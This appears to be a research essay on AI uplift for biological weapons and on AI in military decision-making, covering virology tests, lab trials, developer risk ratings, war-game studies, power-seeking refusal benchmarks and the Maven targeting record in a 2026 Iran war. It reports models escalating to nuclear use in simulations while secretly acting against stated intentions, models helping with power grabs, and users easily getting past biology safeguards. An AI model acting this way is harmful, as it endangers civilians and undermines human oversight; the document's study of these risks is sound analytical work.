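Results at one level do not necessarily hold at the next. Suppose, hypothetically, that a project has five stages and a group has a 50% chance of completing each one, giving it about a 3% chance of completing all five. If AI made one stage certain to succeed, the overall chance would double to 6%. If AI raised every stage from 50% to 60%, the overall chance would reach 8%. A model that helped modestly at every stage could therefore matter more than one that excelled at a single test. This calculation is only illustrative, because real stages are not independent and a group can try again after a failure.

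Forecasters similarly told the Forecasting Research Institute that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would go with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

### Written tests

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, developed the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover why a laboratory experiment went wrong or how to improve it. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do.

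The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen experts averaged 22% on a virology test, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. These scores are low largely because each question offers between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the correct ones. Someone who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get only 26% of six-statement questions right, and someone who did so 91% of the time would get 57% right. The experts may therefore know far more virology than their average score implies, and the gap in knowledge between them and the models may be smaller than the gap in scores.

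The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which presents a new AI model, treats the score as a measure of virology knowledge that is relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out an attack.

A model's high test score matters less if ordinary people cannot get the knowledge out of it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no laboratory experience on eight sets of biology problems, to be done on paper or at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading AI models and others had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, a little more than a threefold increase. The figure of 4.16 in the study's summary is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, higher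 than the experts.

That comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only ten people took the written tests, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people did the programming tasks. Some participants had tested AI models before, so they may have been better at questioning them than most beginners.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not making full use of the models' capabilities. That gap may shrink if future models need less prompting. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards.

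### Planning exercises

Few developers have published experiments in which people plan an attack with and without AI, known as human uplift trials. As of July 2025, only one of seven large developers, Anthropic, had reported one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

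Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable and say it contributed to the stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. But in groups of that size, one or two unusually able people can change the result. In 2024, the research organisation RAND published an exercise using older models that found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI.

Anthropic later tested people with more training. To assess Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, it recruited biologists with doctorates but no expertise in weapons. Graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and credible enough to carry out, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment. The grades depend on the graders' opinion of what would work, which nobody can check by carrying out the plans.

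### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

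The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five harmless tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff trained them in safety but gave them no technical help. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for producing a virus. The models ran without the filters that usually screen biology questions, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the outcome. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

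Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence. On these figures alone, AI appears to have made no difference or done slight harm.

The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably consistent with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the true rate with AI could have been between about 2% and 17%.

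Hong and colleagues had expected the tasks to be much easier. They chose the number of participants on the assumption that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helped at least a little at 86%. This analysis deserves less weight than a planned test because they did it after the main result had proved uninformative, which gives researchers more freedom to choose a method that finds something. The trial is stronger evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models than against a modest one.

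The detailed results also suggest that AI helped modestly. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 stages, the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. But participants with AI thought it less helpful at the end than near the beginning, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

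The trial also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory, the materials and a list of goals, and they tested the steps separately, so nobody had to complete a whole project. Any uplift they measured could disappear for someone without equipment. But a determined group could spend longer than eight weeks and would choose its members more carefully. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

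### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The low success rates seem to support Ouagrham-Gormley's view that biological weapons depend on hands-on, tacit knowledge, since the AI group had plenty of written advice and still failed. But the advice was often wrong. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

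Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for one task, in which people had to choose the right materials before starting the hands-on work. According to the original records, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly but only 12 of them went on to succeed, so it looked as though the other 44 had failed because of the hands-on work.

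The notebooks showed, however, that many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, compared with 21% of all 56.

The higher figure may overstate how well beginners would do. People who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so better advice might not have helped the others as much. Still, the reanalysis weakens the claim that lack of practice was the main obstacle. This matters because advice is the part that newer models can improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

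These tests assessed the newer models' advice but did not measure its effect on people. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used models from 2026, so the best evidence on how much AI helps people do laboratory work concerns models that are now more than a year old.

Researchers also disagree about how much practice an attacker would need. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. One result from the trial supports this claim. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one.

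Jia and her co-authors work at SecureBio, as do some of Zhang's co-authors. SecureBio also developed the virology test and worked with RAND on the reanalysis. These people know the subject well, but their organisation exists to warn about biological risks, and it would be better if more of the evidence came from groups with other starting points. Ouagrham-Gormley studied whole weapons programmes, where organisation and secrecy caused problems as well as technique, and five basic tasks in a well-stocked laboratory do not test her argument about organisation and secrecy.

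### How the developers rate their own models

AI companies use these tests to decide how to release a model. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological risk. A model at CB-1 could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known weapons. A model at CB-2 could do the same for new kinds of weapons, and could replace experts or greatly speed up their work.

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2, partly because of flaws in its scientific judgement. According to *CB Threat Models*, it overcomplicated its plans and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. Two months later, in June 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1, also below CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic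 judged, with some uncertainty, that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise make such weapons.

OpenAI's "High" rating for biology corresponds roughly to CB-1. It covers models that could meaningfully help a person with basic training create a known biological threat. OpenAI first applied the rating in July 2025, to ChatGPT Agent, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could give such help. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers likewise added safeguards to their models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

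A "High" rating may therefore mean only that the company could not rule out that beginners can make weapons with the model.

In all of these self-assessments, the company that sells the model also writes the definition, chooses the tests and interprets the results. A low rating lets the company sell to more people with fewer restrictions, but a high one advertises the product's power, so the direction of any commercial bias is unclear. Anthropic's statement about well-resourced actors deserves some weight because it makes the model harder to release. But outsiders cannot repeat the tests behind it unless they have access to the model without its safeguards.

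### Novices, skilled groups and states

Whether AI in biology spreads power or concentrates it depends on who gains most. Novices have the most room to improve. If AI turned large numbers of them into competent biologists, destructive power would spread to people who had never had it. The written tests suggest AI could give novices the knowledge, but the laboratory trial found no clear sign that it made them competent at practical work.

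Unlike novices, a small group of trained biologists can already do the practical work, and its members know enough to spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why other studies have found that AI speeds up the work of trained researchers. AI could also give such a group knowledge from outside its members' specialties, which they could not easily ask colleagues for if they were working in secret. Laboratory trials with novices do not measure these benefits, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of how much AI helps experts with comparable work.

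State programmes differ even more because they have laboratories, money and trained staff. Whether a beginner can complete a task with a chatbot is hardly relevant to them. If a state laboratory already succeeds at a task 90% of the time, AI could raise its success rate by at most ten percentage points, and a trial that counted successes would probably detect no effect. But AI might still let the laboratory finish in half the time or with a quarter of the staff, and none of these experiments measured such savings.

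A smaller staff would matter for power as well as cost, because a state that needed only a few hundred people, instead of Biopreparat's tens of thousands, would have fewer potential defectors. This applies the theorists' argument about human refusal to a secret laboratory, and no experiment has yet supported it. It also requires AI to replace hands-on workers, which today's models cannot do without robots.

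States can also get around a company's safeguards more easily than novices can. They can develop their own models, modify open-weight ones or demand special access from a domestic supplier. Anthropic's warning about well-resourced actors therefore concerns people the published laboratory trials did not study and filters may not stop.

### Vaccines and early detection

Understanding why an experiment failed can help an attacker, but it much more often helps someone developing a vaccine. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduced a test of 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw laboratory data, such as ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI presents the test as a step towards helping scientists study diseases and develop treatments. A model that improved at these tasks would be a better assistant in almost any biology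 laboratory.

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will first work on detecting outbreaks sooner and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, a copy of the official announcement, gives the lab's budget as £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Faster discovery protects people only if someone can test, manufacture and deliver the resulting vaccine. Small groups can't do this, so the defensive benefits of AI in biology depend on governments and large companies even when the models are widely available. That strengthens states in one sense, but a government that can stop an epidemic quickly also has less reason to watch its whole population for potential attackers.

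### Access for approved users

Developers want to give vaccine researchers the same capabilities they want to keep from attackers. One solution is approved-user access, in which the public gets a model that refuses or diverts sensitive biology questions, while selected organisations get a version with fewer restrictions.

The restrictions can be crude. Claude Fable 5 passes a wide range of biology questions to an older and weaker model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range "sometimes comically" broad. Students and small laboratories get the weaker model's help, as would-be attackers do, unless they can get approval.

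Restricting a model to approved users limits the spread of a dangerous capability by concentrating it among those users. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took a similar approach to nuclear weapons, letting five states keep them and barring other members from acquiring them. The AI company decides who counts as a legitimate scientist, possibly with advice from its government. A national laboratory in London will probably qualify, but a university in a poor country that is trying to track an unfamiliar disease may find it harder to prove its credentials, even though it might need the model more.

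The British laboratory will have access to the companies' most capable relevant models through OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme and a separate arrangement with Anthropic. Google DeepMind also plans to offer access. Much of the companies' £200 million is in credits for using their own models, so the laboratory may build its methods around products it does not control, though having several suppliers makes it less dependent on any one. The people involved also move between government and industry. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, quotes Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's adviser on AI, welcoming the laboratory on behalf of Anthropic.

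The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed most background checks for access to a biology model, so limiting access to approved users would not prevent all misuse. *Silicon meets DNA* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that RAND's researchers therefore treat restricted access as one of several safeguards, along with checks on the purchase of biological materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. The article also reports that specialist biology models can be much smaller than general-purpose ones. Controls on the largest models would therefore not cover them.

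The arrangement also lasts only until an open-weight model is equally capable, because anyone can then run that model without approval. If open-weight models lag in biology by about as much as they do on general tests, 4 to 8 months, approved users would have exclusive access for less time than the fastest Covid-19 vaccines took to develop.

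## Experiments on AI advice in military decisions

If an officer has to approve every target that AI recommends, someone can still refuse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the United States has a policy of human oversight over the use of force but also uses AI to speed up targeting, most recently in the war against Iran. Oversight means little if the officer approves whatever the AI recommends. Experiments have tested how readily people overrule a machine, what language models choose when they play national leaders, and which requests for power the models refuse.

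### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot missiles killed three people, partly because automated systems failed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a series of human and machine failures, to which an established practice of relying on the automatic settings contributed.

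The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, decided otherwise. A good human check has to avoid both mistakes, so counting how often people disagree with AI is not enough to judge whether the check works.

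### An aircraft test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's. Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by shape and practised on five pictures. They then classified ten more, with part of each aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

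The researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to overestimate it, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. The results roughly matched this prediction. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20% of the time after its advice, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. The 16% estimate is the least certain, because three-quarters of participants scored below about a third of the maximum on the scale of knowledge and experience.

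Changing an answer can be reasonable, however, because someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who got every practice picture right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who got none right. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of who defers too much.

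People were also more likely to follow an AI if the researchers described it as extensively tested. In an army, officers would usually get such descriptions from their superiors or the supplier, who may want them to use the system.

### Cadets compared with the public

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis used only the easier pictures, in which looking carefully was enough to find the right answer.

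The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These rates look low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public changed theirs about equally often for both.

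Both groups seemed to reject correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice. This result is doubtful, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easier pictures, and the advice came from an AI four times in nine, which would give about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 analysed. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the person switched answers. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would therefore count as having rejected good advice, and the 45% figure would greatly overstate distrust.

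The finding about wrong advice is sounder, because a person had to abandon a correct answer to be counted. Still, military training may not explain the difference between the cadets and the public. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became much more familiar in between. West Point may also attract people who are harder to sway. One of the three researchers works at West Point.

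People may also trust real systems more than the one in the experiment, which gave wrong advice half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. As a military AI improves, people could find its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

Speed adds to the problem because assessing more targets can produce more mistakes, even at a lower error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team assesses 20 targets a day without AI and gets 10% wrong, which makes two mistakes. With AI it assesses 200 a day and the AI gets 5% wrong, which makes ten. The officers would have to catch eight of those ten to keep the daily number of mistakes at two.

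### Language models in simulated crises

The AI in the aircraft test only had to label a picture, but a general-purpose model could also advise a government on whether to attack. Researchers have had models play national leaders in war games to see what they would choose.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), an early study, found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, and the results also varied by model. The discussions that the models simulated between players lacked real interaction, and the models could not reproduce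 the effects of a player's background and preferences. Lamparth and colleagues advise against using language models for real military decisions.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had later models play much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself.

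On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the other model.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Full nuclear war was rarer.

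| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose full nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, as opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves.

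GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it was cautious and lost all four of its matches against other models. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. Payne suggests that its training made it reluctant to escalate, but that the certainty of defeat could overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

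The models' instructions also encouraged aggression. Some told a model that its opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders was described as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Gemini may have played erratically partly because it was following its assigned role. The study had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have used fewer nuclear weapons under the same rules.

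Payne says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, so the results are more useful as a warning about AI advice than as a forecast of nuclear war. If a deadline can turn a cautious model into an aggressive one, a leader who wanted support for an attack might get it by describing the situation as urgent. A human adviser could question whether the deadline was real, and might resign or talk to the press if the leader ignored those doubts.

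### Whether models refuse to help people take power

Theorists hope that models trained to refuse unlawful orders could replace some of the restraint that soldiers and officials provide. Published tests have begun to measure how often models refuse related requests.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 American and Chinese models requests for help with gaining power, in settings from offices to governments. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which nobody else would lose power. They refused 14.5% when the user wanted someone else to lose power but would gain none, and 23.6% when the user wanted to take that person's or group's power. In this last category, refusals rose from 13.8% when the victim was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society.

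The models treated taking a colleague's position differently from taking power from a society, but they still helped with most of the larger power grabs. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models, so a user refused by one model could often try another. The models were somewhat more likely to refuse people who already had more power, but the evidence for this is weak because it appeared only when the researchers combined all the types of request.

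None of the requests mentioned illegal or harmful methods, and helping may often have been reasonable, so the rates cannot show how models would respond to an order to arrest the opposition. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and a preliminary check of eight models found that reasoning made refusals less common on average. Other research suggests that models do not reliably refuse clearer misuse. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) found that most of the 17 models tested would help with authoritarian states' influence campaigns at least some of the time.

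Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested more directly whether models would help with repression. They gave ten models 96 requests adapted from Andrew Hall's Dictatorship Eval, covering military coups, election manipulation, mass surveillance, suppression of the opposition, ethnic persecution and three other subjects. They mainly aimed to compare groups of models, not to establish how often a model would refuse to help with a coup. On a subset of the requests, the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider than on other harmful requests of similar severity. With only eight models in the comparison, chance could easily have produced this result, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

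Liu and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they asked models for help with lawful, peaceful politics. They wrote 216 requests in matching sets, changing only the names of the cities and the government to set the same activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China. They also refused to help with organising people more often than with expressing an opinion, even when the organising supported the government.

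A refusal can therefore help a government control its citizens, for example when a model will not help them organise a petition, although refusing to help plan a coup restrains would-be rulers. The difference between requests about China and those about other places also appeared among open-weight models, so such restrictions may spread with the weights to users in other countries.

### From volunteers to armies

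In all these experiments, mistakes had no real consequences. Officers might check an AI's advice more carefully if an error could kill someone, or they might rely on it more under stress. The participants also worked alone, while officers answer to superiors. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures could require staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy justified, and good individual judgement would then offer less protection. A cadet who overrules an imaginary AI adviser in a survey may not overrule a real one that a general has praised. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing experienced officers and other ranks next.

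The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as members of the public, so civilians are a poor substitute for officers in this task. If training in other armies has similar effects, surveys of civilians exaggerate automation bias in the military. But cadets are students, and those at one American academy may not resemble conscripts or the officers of an authoritarian state.

Similarly, a language model's answers in a test may not predict what it would do in use. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models and found that they often agreed with authoritarian statements in psychological questionnaires but expressed such views much less in realistic tasks. A model that launches nuclear weapons in a game might give sober advice to a real planning staff, but this has to be tested for each system. The successors to the models in Payne's games may also behave differently.

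A military version of a model may also differ from the public one, because an army can change the model's instructions, fine-tune it on classified material or ask for weaker safeguards, as the Pentagon has done. Refusal rates from public models could therefore overstate how often the version on a classified network would refuse.

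## Records of AI in military operations

Only wartime records show how armies use real AI advisers, because experiments have cadets respond to imaginary ones. These records are harder to interpret than experiments, since armies don't assign AI to strikes at random and they choose what to disclose. Most public knowledge comes from officials, the companies that sell the software, anonymous sources and groups that count civilian deaths. The fullest record concerns the Maven Smart System, which the US military used in its 2026 war with Iran.

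### How the Maven Smart System works

Project Maven began in 2017 as a narrow experiment. Drones were sending back more video than analysts could watch, and the Pentagon wanted software to search it, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Contractors trained image models on thousands of hours of video, starting with footage from Somalia. These models find and label objects such as people, vehicles and buildings, but they cannot read a report or weigh one target against another.

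The data company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which puts those detections on a shared map with other intelligence. The language model is a more recent addition. It lets officers question the system in ordinary English, and in the Iran war it was Anthropic's Claude. From first data to damage report, the process has five steps:

1. The software combines more than 150 streams of data, including satellite images, drone video and text.
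2. Image models mark objects that may be targets.
3. The language model summarises the intelligence and helps to rank the candidates.
4. The software matches a target with the aircraft or weapons available, and officers approve or reject the strike.
5. After the strike, the system analyses the results to help commanders judge whether it worked.

The approval step used to involve intelligence analysts, imagery experts, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Maven software now processes the raw intelligence first, and most of these people see a target only afterwards.

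The early image models were much more accurate in some places than in others. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relayed a report that they were about 80% accurate a week after combat trials began. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about the project, found that accuracy fell below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for the version in use in 2026, or for how well Claude ranks targets.

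### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington research organisation CSIS, calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the total at 13,000 after one month, while the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives the same total after 38 days. The longer period is more likely, because the US government was claiming 11,000 targets around the 32nd day. Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days is an average of about 340 a day.

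The main account of Claude's role comes from the Washington Post, as relayed by A News. Two people familiar with the system said that during the planning, Maven and Claude together proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and gave their exact coordinates. Their account does not separate Claude's work from Maven's. The coordinates, for example, may have come from a military database that Claude only read. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude: Maven's algorithms identify possible targets, and Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities.

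O'Connor reports that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs US operations in the Middle East as head of Central Command, had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". Güngör (2026), in *CENTCOM chief advised halt of Iran strikes due to 'exhausted' targets*, reports that Cooper meant only a two-week campaign around the Strait of Hormuz. NV's *Командующий войсками США на Ближнем Востоке считает, что бить по району Ормузского* adds that US forces had never struck 20% of the targets they had chosen for the main campaign. US forces therefore still had targets in Iran, but had run out of those that Cooper thought worth hitting without a return to full-scale war.

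### Where the claim about 20 people and 2,000 comes from

Many reports on Maven repeat the claim that 20 people can now do the work of 2,000. *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, from the Bulgarian business site Money.bg, presents this as a fact about the Iran war, saying the technology lets about 20 people do in a few hours what took 2,000 analysts weeks.

The claim predates the war and comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the comparison, in which the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance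 puts the corps's team at 20 soldiers and confirms that the setting was an exercise.

The comparison is between a team in training and a wartime staff from two decades earlier. Nobody was shooting at the 20 soldiers or jamming their communications, and their mistakes killed no one. Some of the reduction in staff must also have come from ordinary software, because CSET describes the older process as manual and full of inefficiencies. Language models probably contributed little, since military planners say Claude and Maven were paired in roughly the year before the war. The figure also excludes the analysts who fill the databases and the engineers who keep Maven running. The exercises are good evidence that a targeting staff can shrink a great deal, but not that it can shrink a hundredfold in combat.

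*The AI War on Iran*, from Democracy Now!, quotes a different claim by Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the product. He said that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, this means each person planned more than a thousand times as many targets per month, a gain at least ten times larger than the one in the exercise claim.

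CSET also reported that the army's ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. A commander working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people shared them equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. Many of these decisions would be minor, but a strike on a building is not, and the first day in Iran showed what can happen when nobody examines a strike closely.

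### The school in Minab

On 28 February, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who put the death toll at 168 or more.

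The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 a wall separated the school from the compound, and satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch and brightly painted walls. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that an American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

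The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* also cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 images, which clearly show it.

Several safeguards were also missing. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left little time to check targets, and Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school. The investigators do not know whether such a review would have caught the mistake.

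AI's role remains unclear. Officials said some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence, though nobody has explained why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. No public account establishes whether an image model examined the site, whether Claude read or ranked the site's file, or whether any officer looked at a recent photograph.

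The false label was in the database before Maven processed it, and it could have misled a staff that used no AI. AI more plausibly contributed by removing the hours in which someone might have rechecked the label, and by giving people a reason to think a check was unnecessary, which would be automation bias. But the political demand for speed and the staff cuts could also explain why no one rechecked it, and there is not enough evidence to separate their effects from AI's.

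After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already found some. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial inquiry had judged US forces likely responsible by early March. Democratic senators demanded the results in July, and in September officials said the full report had been almost complete for months. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold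 the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

In a published report, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The report is not binding.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One mistaken strike cannot show whether AI makes such mistakes more common. Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths, tried to answer that question with older data. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines US strikes in Somalia, where Maven's image models arrived in December 2017. Maven had no language model at the time. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the figures, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

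| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
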